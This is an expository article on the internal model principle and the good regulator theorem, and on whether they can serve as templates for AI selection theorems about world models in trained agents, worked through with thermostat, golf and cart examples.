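# The internal model principle as a template for selection theorems about AI

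## Regulators, world models and selection theorems

The internal model principle is a result in control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering that deals with steering systems. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in the mid-1970s. According to the principle, a controller that brings an error to exactly zero, and still does so after small changes to the system it acts on, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

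An engineer using the internal model principle infers something about a controller's internal structure from what it achieves. AI safety researchers would like to reason the same way about neural networks. Training rewards a network for what it does but doesn't specify how, so even its makers know little about how it works. A world model is information that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. If every network that achieved a certain kind of performance had to contain a world model, researchers could be confident it was there before they looked for it, and some proposals for making AI safe need that guarantee.

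The principle now covers far more than its first proof did. In *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe it as a template for many theorems, each with its own setting and assumptions. They note that control engineers mostly use it to design controllers, while biologists and neuroscientists use it to decide what to look for inside an existing organism. This second use is much closer to the study of a trained network, which also already exists.

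### A heated room

A room with a heater and a thermostat is a standard first example of a control system, and appears in the lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems*. The *plant* is the system under control, here the room. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the *controller* processes the sensor's signal and drives the heater. The *error* is the difference between the set temperature and the room's actual temperature. Disturbances such as doors opening, people coming and going, and changes in the weather push the error away from zero.

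Suppose now that the only disturbance is the outside temperature, and that it rises and falls in a smooth daily cycle. The *exosystem* is the process behind that cycle. It acts on the room, and nothing the heater does acts back on it. In the glossary of Isidori and Marconi (2008), *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, the exosystem covers commands as well as disturbances, so a programme that sets the room to 16 °C at night and 20 °C by day would also belong to it. In symbols, with a dot for the rate of change over time:

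$$\dot w = s(w), \qquad \dot x = f(w, x, u), \qquad e = h(w, x)$$

Here $w$ is the state of the exosystem, $x$ the state of the plant, $u$ the controller's output and $e$ the error. Neither $x$ nor $u$ appears in the equation for $w$, so the plant and controller cannot affect the exosystem, just as a heater cannot change the weather. The controller has to keep $x$ bounded and bring $e$ to zero over time, whatever state the exosystem starts in.

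What a controller can achieve depends on what its designer can assume about $w$. The problem is much simpler if a sensor measures $w$ in real time, but Isidori and Marconi regard that case as unrealistic. If the designer can assume nothing about $w$, the most to hope for is a bound on the error. Exact cancellation is a reasonable goal in the intermediate case, where $w$ follows a known differential equation from an unknown starting point. An example is a daily temperature cycle whose amplitude and phase are unknown.

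An ordinary thermostat does not meet the exact standard. It switches the heater on when the room gets too cold and off when the room gets too warm, and the temperature varies in between. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard that a thermostat can meet. It defines a "good set" of states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C, and requires only that the system stay inside it.

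### An agent and its regret

AI researchers mostly use other terms. An *agent* receives observations from an *environment* and returns actions, and its *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, describes the agent and environment as two halves of one dynamical system, each taking the other's output as its input, and notes that control theorists often call the halves controller and plant. The terms don't quite match, because "environment" usually covers both the plant and the exosystem, and most environments in AI aren't divided into what the agent can influence and what it can't.

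Performance needs a different measure too. *Regret* is the shortfall of an agent's performance from the best achievable, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines it on about the simplest agent there could be. The agent makes one choice between two actions, L and R, which succeed with probabilities $u_L$ and $u_R$. It picks L with probability $q$. Its overall chance of success is

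$$V = q\,u_L + (1-q)\,u_R,$$

and if $V^*$ is the highest chance that any $q$ would give, the normalized regret is $\delta = 1 - V/V^*$. Say L succeeds 80% of the time and R 20%, and the agent picks L three times in four. Then $V = 0.65$, $V^* = 0.8$ and $\delta$ is about 0.19.

If the odds are 51% and 49%, an agent that always picks the worse action has a regret of only about 0.04. So low regret is only evidence that an agent tells two situations apart if confusing them would noticeably worsen its performance. This limit applies to any theorem that assumes low regret.

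### From behaviour to structure

John Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, named the kind of result that AI safety researchers want here. A *selection theorem* is a result about which agent structures a selection process will favour across some broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, neural network training or competition for profit. Wentworth calls an agent's structure its type signature, which covers the agent's main components, how they pass information to one another and to the environment, and how this abstract description relates to the physical agent.

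A selection theorem doesn't have to involve selection. It can be a proof that every optimal system has some property, because a process that selects hard for performance should end up near the optimum. Wentworth's leading example is the coherence theorems, which show that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. He also counts the good regulator theorem as a selection theorem. This is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

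The hard part is proving that an agent must have a world model. Nayebi points out that the classical results on acting under uncertainty are constructive. They show that an agent *can* act optimally by tracking probabilities over hidden states, but they leave open whether some agent could do equally well without anything similar.

The most ambitious selection theorem proposed so far would settle the *agent-like structure problem*. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the same field, raised the problem in 2019 when he asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The page *Agent structure problem*, which traces this history, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture", which seems right because nobody has settled what "agent-like behaviour" or "agent-like architecture" should mean. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) gives a sharper version. If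 a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states, is it very likely to contain a world model and a search process?

Wentworth requires a solution to prove that a system contains a search process and a world model. The search process takes in a goal, from a broad range of possible goals, and returns a plan that achieves it, though it need not try every action one by one. The world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each must be a separate part, meaning that the rest of the system interacts with it only through those inputs and outputs. Proving that a system acts *as if* it had these parts is not enough, so Wentworth rules out both the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem as solutions. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and a proof.

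The answer may not be a plain yes. Altair gives the example of a class of environments containing only mazes without loops. A policy that follows the left-hand wall escapes every one of them without containing a map or a plan. A giant lookup table is a stronger counterexample, because it lists an action for every possible sequence of observations and so can reproduce the behaviour of any policy over a finite time. Altair suggests two ways to rule out such tables. One is to cap the length of the policy's description, since a table grows exponentially with time. The other is to require robustness, since a table will eventually lack an entry for some sequence of observations as the class of environments grows.

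A commenter on Wentworth's post described a case that neither filter obviously catches. An agent starts with any plan and repeatedly draws a batch of candidate world models, scores each by how well it fits the data, adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that does better under the higher-scoring models, and discards the batch. The plan should converge to the one that an agent with a separate model and planner would choose, yet the computer's memory never holds a model of the agent's overall beliefs. The commenter grants that this takes more computation, and suggests proving that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. Such a result would be a real selection theorem, with efficiency as the selection pressure.

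In a review of *Selection Theorems*, a reader writing as DragonGod also objects that base large language models, which haven't been further trained to be assistants, don't fit the usual picture of an agent, and that theorems about agents alone could miss the systems that end up mattering.

### Four meanings of "it contains a model"

Much of the disagreement about these results comes from the verb "contains", which is used for at least four claims. Proving one often does not prove the others.

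*Tracking* is the weakest. The system's internal state is a function of the world's state, so the two correspond, as in a thermometer. In the LessWrong discussion *without models*, a commenter used this example against an article that claimed thermostats have no model. The commenter argued that a thermometer's reading corresponds to the temperature around it, which on a broad enough definition is a model, though a very small one.

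*Copying* concerns change over time. Write $F$ for the rule that takes the world from its present state $w$ to its next one, and $G$ for the rule by which the system's internals move on by themselves. The internals copy the world if some map $\varphi$ from world states to internal states satisfies

$$\varphi(F(w)) = G(\varphi(w)).$$

A system copies the world's dynamics if there is a map from world states to internal states that gives the same result whether the world takes a step before the map is applied or the internals take a step after it. The map must also send different world states to different internal states. Otherwise a brick would qualify, since every world state could map to its single unchanging state. A thermometer does not qualify, because nothing in it generates the next value, and it stops following the room's temperature when sealed off from the room. The internal model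 principle shows that a regulator copies the exosystem in this sense.

*Extractability* means that an outsider can compute a model of the environment from the agent's choices, or from its responses to a carefully chosen series of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a proof of this kind to agents that choose partly at random, although the extracted model is less accurate. In that title, "contain" means that the information can be recovered from what the agent does.

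Most people who hear the phrase probably think of *use*, where the system consults its model to predict the results of possible actions and acts on those predictions. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats world models this way, as what agents use to anticipate the consequences of candidate actions. Wentworth's structure problem also requires use, with the model and the search in separate parts.

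A wall clock is enough to distinguish some of these. Suppose one hangs in the heated room, and the outside temperature depends only on the time of day. The position of the clock's hands is then a function of the exosystem's state, and the hands move in step with it under their own power. The clock therefore tracks the daily cycle and copies it. But the clock isn't connected to the heater, so removing it or setting it six hours wrong wouldn't change the room's temperature. The heater doesn't use the clock, because if a regulator uses a model, changing the model should change the regulator's actions.

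The thermostat's thermometer is a harder case, because its reading does drive the heater. But the thermostat only compares that reading with the set temperature and flips a switch. It does not predict what the room would do if the heater stayed off. So part of a system can track the environment, and even help control it, without the system using a model to choose between actions.

Being able to extract a world model from an agent's responses also doesn't show that the agent uses one. A lookup table can reproduce an agent's responses exactly, so any calculation that works from the responses alone gives the same model for both, even though the table does no planning. Conversely, a planner that only ever pursues one goal could use a rich model and reveal very little of it in its choices.

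For any of the four, it also matters what the model is a model of. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden switch is either 0 or 1. One action resets the switch by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and the agent gets a noisy reading after each action. A model that predicts the readings under every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because a long run of leaving the switch alone can produce infinitely many degrees of confidence about its position. If a simple controller always resets the switch after leaving it alone once or twice, those long runs never happen, and a model with finitely many states can predict the readings that do occur. A compact model that researchers find in a trained agent may therefore describe the agent's own routine and be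 useless for predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently.

A system that only ever faces one routine can succeed with a model of that routine, a lookup table, or a simple rule such as following the wall of a maze. These shortcuts begin to fail when the maze, the physics of the room or the goal changes, so requiring robustness might rule them out. In the internal model principle, the error must still go to zero after every sufficiently small change in the plant. Training imposes looser requirements, and only in the situations it includes. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test. The question is whether any robustness requirement that a trained system could meet is strong enough to force tracking, copying, extractability or use, and if so, which of them.

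## The good regulator theorem

The first supposed proof that a good regulator needs a model did not require the regulator to be robust. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anyone who builds a successful regulator must also build a model of the system, whether they mean to or not. They thought this also settled the question in neuroscience of whether the brain must model its environment, since the brain regulates its owner's survival.

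Researchers still cite the theorem as if it had shown this, though its proof, which is short enough to check, establishes much less. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* mentions an advice paper for new robotics students that cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, accepts that regulation requires an internal model and disputes only whether such a model could make a machine conscious.

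### The proof

In the theorem, $S$ is the state of the system, $R$ is the regulator's action, and the outcome $Z$ is a fixed function of both, $Z = \psi(R, S)$. In the heated room, $S$ could be the outside temperature, $R$ the heater's setting and $Z$ the temperature indoors. $S$ varies at random with fixed probabilities. A regulator is a rule $P(R \mid S)$ that gives the probability of each action in each state.

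Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

The first step is to show that a best regulator produces only one outcome in each state. Suppose it sometimes produced $z_1$ and sometimes $z_2$ in the same state. One of these must be at least as likely overall as the other, so the regulator could produce that one more often in this state and the other less often. Making two probabilities more unequal while keeping their sum fixed lowers the entropy, so the original regulator wasn't the best. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives an example with three equally likely states. The regulator produces $z_1$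 in two of them, and in the third it tosses a coin between an action that leads to $z_1$ and one that leads to $z_3$. The entropy is about 0.65 bits, and it drops to zero if the regulator always takes the first action in the third state.

An optimal regulator might still choose at random between several actions that lead to the same outcome. The second step removes this randomness by picking one of those actions for each state and always taking it. The outcomes don't change, and $R$ is now a deterministic function of $S$, written $R = h(S)$. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

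So the theorem shows that at least one best regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby admit that other regulators can do equally well without being models in this sense, but dismiss them as "unnecessarily complex". Thobani doubts that they are, because a regulator without noise could be harder to build than one with noise.

### A model that carries no information

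An example from Thobani shows how little "model" means here. A golfer putts towards a hole whose position varies, but the green slopes so that the ball rolls in whatever the angle of the putter. $S$ is the position of the hole, $R$ is the angle of the putter, and $Z$ is whether the ball goes in. Thobani's regulator always uses 63°. The table compares it with two other regulators for three equally likely hole positions, taking 90° as straight ahead.

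| Position of the hole | Constant angle | Angle aimed at the hole | Random angle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 63° | 117° | 60° to 120° | In |
| Centre | 63° | 90° | 60° to 120° | In |
| Right | 63° | 63° | 60° to 120° | In |
| *Information about the position* | *0 bits* | *1.58 bits* | *0 bits* | |

All three regulators are optimal, since the outcome never varies, and the theorem excludes only the random one. The constant regulator counts as a "model" of the hole's position just as much as the aimed one does, though nobody could learn anything about the hole from it. If simplicity meant using the fewest angles, the constant regulator would be the simplest. The theorem therefore doesn't even guarantee that a regulator tracks the world, unless a constant internal state counts as tracking.

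Wentworth (2021) also points out, in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, that Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but their proof uses $P(R \mid S)$, which gives the regulator direct access to the system's state. A regulator that just copied its input to its output would then count as a model. Wentworth calls Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper he has seen.

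### Why low entropy isn't enough

Conant and Ashby begin with a more natural standard, in which a regulator succeeds if it keeps the outcome within a set of good ones. They then switch to outcome entropy, which doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are good. Harwood repeats an example of a thermostat that almost always brings the room to 350 °F (about 177 °C). This would kill anyone in the room, but the outcome entropy is close to zero.

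Thobani suggests a charitable reading, in which keeping the outcome within a narrow range is the hard part and where the range lies is a matter of choice. That works for a thermostat with a dial. It fails when the easiest outcome to guarantee is a bad one. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage, where attempts to clean them succeed only some of the time. If cleaning worked half the time, the outcome would have one bit of entropy. Doing nothing guarantees dirty streets, so it has zero entropy and counts as the better regulator. (The example needs some randomness that the regulator can't observe. The original theorem excludes this, but most real systems have it.)

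Entropy can support a more informative theorem if the regulator has to beat a baseline. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains one that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. Call a policy *blind* if its actions are statistically independent of the system's state, as the constant and random golfers' are. If $S$ is now the state before the action and $Z$ the state after it, then

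$$H(S) - H(Z) \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{blind}} + I(S;R).$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution, and $I(S;R)$ is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits that each carries about the other. The inequality applies to any policy, optimal or not, so a policy that reduces entropy by two bits more than $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ must track the state, with actions that carry at least two bits of information about it. Earplugs reduce noise blindly, but noise-cancelling headphones do better by measuring the incoming sound and producing its inverse.

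It still has the same problem with entropy. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) considers an agent that has to go outside equipped for the weather. A blind agent that always stays at home fails every time, but its outcome is perfectly predictable. This makes the baseline so high that the inequality can't show that an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has any information about the weather. The post proves a similar inequality for how close the outcomes come to a chosen goal, which does show in this example that the successful agent needs information. Neither inequality specifies what form the information takes inside the agent.

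### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two stages. In the first, the regulator receives an observation $X$ that may reveal only part of $S$, and it maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. For each observation $x$, it chooses $P(r \mid x)$ to maximize

$$\sum_{r,s,z} u(z)\,P(z \mid r,s)\,P(r \mid x)\,P(s \mid x).$$

Apart from the regulator's own choice, the observation affects this sum only through the *posterior distribution* $P(s \mid x)$, the probabilities of the system's states given what the regulator has observed. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It behaves as if it computed the posterior and acted on that alone.

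Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves the same for regulators that minimize entropy, and stresses that all these results concern behaviour. They imply only that a regulator's internal structure is compatible with that behaviour, so the golfer with the constant angle still satisfies them.

The second stage adds a delay. The regulator receives $X$ and stores something about it, which Wentworth calls $M$. Only then does it receive $Y$, which determines the task, and it must act on $M$ and $Y$ without going back to $X$. Wentworth adds two conditions:

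- The tasks are varied enough that, for any two observations with different posteriors, at least one task has a different best action.
- $M$ holds as little information as possible while still allowing the best action in every task.

If two observations have different posteriors, some task requires different actions after them, so the regulator must store something different for each. If they have the same posterior, no task requires different actions, and storing anything different would waste memory. Therefore

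$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x').$$

Suppose the observation is a morning forecast that gives a 10%, 40% or 90% chance of rain. If the regulator only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and an umbrella is worth carrying when rain is more likely than not, it can treat the 10% and 40% forecasts as the same. If it also has to decide whether to take a bet that is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 25%, it has to distinguish those two forecasts. With a bet for every possible threshold, it has to store the exact probability. But it must not store which newspaper the forecast came from if two newspapers give the same probability.

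The conclusion is substantial because the tasks vary. A regulator with a memory limit and only the golfer's one task need not store anything. If the tasks varied but memory were unlimited, the regulator could store the whole observation, which would include the information a model needs. The memory limit only removes the information a model doesn't need. The delay matters because a regulator that still had the observation when the task arrived wouldn't need a memory.

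A commenter on the post applied this to neural networks, with the training data as $X$, the network's weights as $M$ and new test images as $Y$. Another cautioned that real training data might not be varied enough to fully satisfy the first condition, but expected that a network would increasingly store only the information that had mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth broadly agreed, but said that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully working out which part of the network plays which role. The theorem also requires the regulator to act optimally in every task with the smallest possible memory, and training guarantees neither. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly describes the original theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in the real world.

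The proof shows that $M$ has a different value for each posterior, but those values could be arbitrary labels such as A, B and C. A later commenter on Wentworth's post points out that the same $M$ can be optimal for many different systems, so an outsider can't recover the posterior from $M$ alone. The outsider also needs the agent's strategy, meaning what the agent does in each task for each value of $M$. So even under Wentworth's assumptions, someone trying to read a world model from a network's activations may not be able to interpret the stored state without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

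*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that theorems of this kind are close to trivial, because a probability distribution is by definition the smallest complete summary of what is known about an outcome. A reply, apparently from Wentworth, agrees entirely about the original theorem and "at least somewhat" about the repair. The criticism seems fair to the mathematics, but the repair is still useful because it identifies uncertainty about the next task as a pressure that could force a system to keep information about its world.

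### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues drop nearly all of these assumptions. Their theorem covers every system that can stay within a good set of states, and the system doesn't have to be optimal, simple or able to observe its whole environment. To get this generality, they define having a model differently.

Let $x$ be the agent's state and $y$ the environment's. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if there is some non-empty set $K$ of pairs $(x, y)$ that lies inside the good set and that the combined system never leaves once it is in it. An observer can then attribute to the agent, in state $x$, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

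$$B(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in K\,\}.$$

After the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, its new belief must include every environment state that its old belief, the action and the reading leave possible. It may also include states that these rule out, which amounts to forgetting. The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update in this way and always imply that its goal is met.

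For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C, and turns the heater on below 20 °C and off above 24 °C. Suppose also that the room warms when the heater is on, cools when it is off, and never changes by more than one degree between readings. When the heater is on, an observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is between 19 °C and 24 °C. When the heater is off, the observer can interpret it as believing that the room is between 20 °C and 25 °C. Each switch updates the belief correctly, and both beliefs imply that the room is within the permitted range.

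The proof mostly consists of redescribing a set of states that the system never leaves as a set of beliefs, held by the agent, that never turns out wrong. The theorem is therefore very general, but the model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it a single belief about the door that never changes. At the other extreme is a detective, who rules out suspects as evidence comes in and whose beliefs in this sense would reflect real knowledge of the case. Virgo and colleagues conclude, against Conant and Ashby, that a designer need not start by building a model.

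They also stress that the beliefs belong partly to the observer, who chooses the goal and the set $K$. This is a serious limitation for a selection theorem, because if every successful system has a model, finding one in a trained network adds nothing to knowing that the network succeeds. The theorem doesn't answer the more useful question of how much the attributed beliefs vary with the network's internal state.

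### No dynamics and no changes to the system

Conant and Ashby's theorem has no dynamics. The system takes a state, the regulator responds, and an outcome $Z$ follows. A commenter on Harwood's second post objected that the theorem leaves out time and that the regulator never receives information about $Z$, so the theorem doesn't cover a real room thermostat. Harwood replied that it was a toy model and recommended the internal model principle for anyone wanting a similar result for systems that change continuously.

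Conant and Ashby discussed regulators that respond to errors, but considered them inferior. Their example is a cow whose brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat when its blood cools. Because the blood has to cool first, they concluded that such a regulator can never remove all the variation. But a regulator that works over time can use early errors to prevent later ones. If the disturbance follows a fixed rule, the error can die away completely. Their theorem can't describe this because it covers only a single response.

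A result about regulation over time doesn't necessarily imply that the controller has a model. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton (2026) shows that keeping a noisy system in a steady state requires information to flow to the controller at least as fast as the system would gain entropy if left alone. This sets a minimum rate of tracking but doesn't establish whether the controller could predict anything with its sensors switched off. A doorstop satisfies Virgo and colleagues' theorem, which also covers systems that change over time.

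None of these theorems requires the same regulator to keep working after the system changes, either. Conant and Ashby let the probabilities of $S$ drift slowly, but they also let the mapping $h$ change in response. Wentworth varies the task, but the regulator's best strategy still depends on fixed probabilities and fixed rules for each task. On Thobani's green, the golfer who always putts at 63° relies on the slope to steer the ball into the hole. If someone levelled the green, that golfer would miss the holes on the left and in the centre, while the one who aimed at the hole could still sink all three.

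## The internal model principle for linear systems

The internal model principle, by contrast, covers only regulators that keep working when the system changes slightly. A single equation is enough to show how much difference that makes:

$$\dot x = -ax + bu + d$$

Let $x$ be how many degrees a heated room is above its set temperature, so the target is $x = 0$. The room drifts back to the set temperature by itself at rate $a$, $b$ is the strength of the heater, and $u$ is the heater's output above or below its usual level. The disturbance $d$ is constant but unknown, like the effect of a steady draught. The designer believes that $a$ and $b$ are both 1.

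### Measuring the disturbance or integrating the error

Suppose a sensor measures $d$, and the controller applies $u = -d$. If $b = 1$, the two terms cancel and $x$ goes to zero for every $d$. If the heater is 10% stronger than the designer thought, so that $b = 1.1$, the controller overcompensates and the room settles at $x = -0.1d$. It stays there because the controller receives $d$ but not $x$, and $d$ carries no information about the heater. A change in $a$ wouldn't have revealed the problem, since with $b = 1$ the error goes to zero for any positive $a$. So whether a controller is robust depends on which parameters change.

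Now remove the sensor for $d$ and give the controller the error instead. It adds up the error over time and pushes against the total:

$$\dot z = x, \qquad u = -kz, \qquad k > 0$$

The room and the controller can settle only if $z$ stops changing, and $z$ stops changing only when $x = 0$. This argument doesn't depend on the values of $a$, $b$ or $d$. Whether the room settles does depend on $a$ and $b$, and it settles whenever both are positive. With $k = 1$, the total $z$ settles at $d/b$. The heater's output is then $-d$ if $b = 1$ and about $-0.91d$ if $b = 1.1$, in each case exactly the amount needed to keep $x$ at 0.

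Engineers used integral control long before anyone proved that it was necessary. According to *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), research at Bell Telephone Laboratories had established by the 1930s that feedback of the error alone leaves some error unless the controller reacts extremely strongly, while adding an integrator removes the error completely with only moderate reactions. The integrator is the "I" in PID control, a standard industrial design.

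At zero error the integrator obeys $\dot z = 0$, and the constant disturbance obeys $\dot d = 0$. These are the same equation, so the integrator is a copy of the exosystem, with $\varphi(d) = d/(bk)$ mapping world states to internal states. Different disturbances give different values of $z$, as copying requires. But $z$ is a scaled version of the disturbance, so an engineer who read $z$ from the controller could work out what the heater was doing, but would also need to know $b$ to work out $d$.

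### A disturbance that oscillates

An integrator may seem too simple to call a model, since a constant has hardly any dynamics to copy, so an oscillating disturbance is a better test. Let $d$ be a sinusoid of known frequency $\omega$ but unknown amplitude and phase, so that $\ddot d = -\omega^2 d$.

Integral control can make this case worse. With $\omega$, $a$, $b$ and $k$ all equal to 1, the error swings with the same amplitude as the disturbance. With the heater at a constant output, the error's amplitude would be 71% of the disturbance's. The integrator's corrections come too late and partly add to the swings.

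The controller needs an oscillator instead:

$$\dot z_1 = z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = -\omega^2 z_1 + x, \qquad u = -kz_2$$

When $x = 0$, these equations reduce to $\ddot z_1 = -\omega^2 z_1$, which is the disturbance's equation. The error must vanish for a reason similar to the earlier one. If $x$ kept oscillating at frequency $\omega$, it would drive the oscillator at its resonant frequency, making its oscillations grow without limit. That can't happen in a stable loop, and this loop is stable for all positive $a$, $b$ and $k$. The designer builds in only the frequency, and the early errors set the oscillator's amplitude and phase.

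A controller that must handle several kinds of signal needs a copy of each. *Tracking and Regulation*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of a cart on a spring that must move to a constant target position while a force pushes it back and forth at 10 radians per second. Its controller has five modes. (A *mode* of a linear system is a pattern of motion that the system can produce with no input, such as staying constant, dying away or oscillating at some frequency.) One mode is constant, like the target, two make up an oscillation at 10 radians per second, like the force, and the other two help to stabilize the cart.

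### When the plant already has the right mode

The same notes give a case in which the controller seems to need no model. If the cart has no spring, it can stand still at any position without a push, so the plant already has the constant mode. The controller has no integrator, yet the cart comes to rest exactly at any constant target.

But suppose the cart is attached to a spring 1% as stiff as the one in the first example. Holding the cart at the target now takes a small constant push. The controller has no integrator, so it can produce a constant push only in response to a constant error, and the cart stops about 6% short. The cart could previously stand still anywhere, but the new spring has moved the plant's mode and now pulls the cart back towards one position. A controller with its own integrator would keep increasing the push until the cart reached the target.

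A small change in the cart's mass would have done no harm, because a slightly heavier cart without a spring can still rest at any position. The plant's mode is therefore a reliable substitute for a model only if no change that can occur would shift that mode.

This case also shows why the wording of the principle matters. *The Internal Model Principle* (2018), a handout for a Purdue University control course, gives a textbook's informal version, which requires a model of the environment's dynamics somewhere in the closed loop. The springless cart meets that requirement without any model in the controller. Francis and Wonham's theorem is stronger because it places the model in the controller.

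### Francis and Wonham's theorem

*Synthesis of multivariable regulators: the internal model principle* (Francis, Sebakhy and Wonham, 1974) explains how to build such controllers. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) argues that every robust controller must have this structure, and *The internal model principle of control theory* (Francis and Wonham, 1976) followed. Control theorists also credit Davison, who worked on the same problem at about the same time.

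The theorem concerns linear systems with any number of variables. In a form close to that of Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, the exosystem, plant and error are

$$\dot w = Sw, \qquad \dot x = Ax + Bu + Ew, \qquad e = Cx + Du + Fw,$$

and the controller is

$$\dot z = G_1 z + G_2 e, \qquad u = Kz.$$

The capital letters are matrices of fixed numbers. For the room with an integrator, $A = -a$, $B = b$, $S = G_1 = 0$ and $K = -k$. The theorem makes four assumptions:

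- The exosystem's signals don't die away by themselves. If they did, the controller wouldn't need to cancel them.
- The loop is stable, so $x$ and $z$ return to zero when there is no outside signal.
- The error goes to zero from every starting state of the exosystem, plant and controller.
- Stability and zero error both survive every sufficiently small change in the plant's parameters and in the way outside signals enter it, which means $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$, $E$ and $F$. The matrix $S$ does not change.

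The last assumption is *structural stability*, which requires the error to be exactly zero after small changes but doesn't require the controller to cope with large ones. The controller that measured $d$ fails this requirement because any change in $b$, however small, leaves some error.

Under these assumptions, Francis and Wonham show that the controller must use feedback from the variable it regulates, and that the feedback path must include what they call a "suitably reduplicated model" of the exosystem's dynamics. "Reduplicated" means one copy for each regulated variable. For an exosystem that produces constants and sinusoids, *Robust Controllers for Regular Linear Systems with Infinite-Dimensional Exosystems* (2016) gives an exact condition. If there are $p$ regulated variables, then for every frequency $\omega_k$ of the exosystem

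$$\dim \ker(i\omega_k I - G_1) \ge p.$$

In words, a controller whose error input is zero must be able to oscillate at frequency $\omega_k$ in at least $p$ independent ways. A constant signal counts as an oscillation at frequency zero.

The requirement for feedback follows from the same kind of failure as in the first example. A controller that never receives the error can't correct for a change that affects only the error. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) states the precise condition that some fixed linear combination of the controller's measurements must equal the error. A hallway thermometer wouldn't be enough to control a bedroom's temperature, even if the bedroom were normally exactly two degrees colder, because better insulation in the bedroom would change that difference.

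The converse also holds. According to Paunonen and Pohjolainen, a controller that stabilizes the loop is robust if and only if it contains the right internal model. Designers can therefore build in a copy of the exosystem and then choose the rest of the controller to stabilize the loop. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi explain that this works because a linear loop driven by the same exosystem ends up oscillating at the same frequencies even when the plant changes, as long as the loop remains stable. The copy can then still produce the signal that the changed plant needs.

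The plant must be capable of the task. *Tracking and Regulation* gives the example of holding a pendulum on a cart at a constant tilt. The cart would have to accelerate forever, so no controller can do this stably, whatever model it contains.

### How perturbation removes coincidences

The need for one copy per regulated variable is the least obvious part of the theorem, and it is also where the idea of the proof is easiest to follow. Consider two rooms, each with its own heater, and one constant disturbance $d$ that affects the second room twice as much:

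$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + u_1 + d, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + u_2 + 2d$$

One integrator is enough at first, because there is only one unknown number. Let $\dot z = x_1$, $u_1 = -z$ and $u_2 = -2z$. Feedback from the first room drives $z$ to $d$, so the second heater's input goes to $-2d$, which happens to be exactly the right value. Both errors go to zero, even though the controller never uses the second room's temperature.

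If the second heater becomes 10% stronger, the second room settles at $x_2 = -0.2d$. This is because one integrator can only produce outputs in a fixed ratio, and the required ratio has changed from 1:2 to about 1:1.82. As the strengths of the heaters and the effects of the disturbance vary slightly, the required pair of outputs varies over a small two-dimensional region. A controller that can hold only one independent constant can't reach every point in that region, so it needs two integrators, one for each room, even though there is only one disturbance.

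The same counting works for $p$ variables and any frequency. When the error is zero, the controller receives no input, so its output at frequency $\omega_k$ can come only from its own modes at that frequency. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2013), in *Reduced Order Internal Models in Robust Output Regulation*, show that these modes must produce an output that the plant turns into exactly the required signal, and that only the plant's response at the exosystem's frequencies matters here. If small changes to the plant can alter that response in every direction, the required outputs cover a $p$-dimensional region, so the controller needs $p$ independent modes at each frequency.

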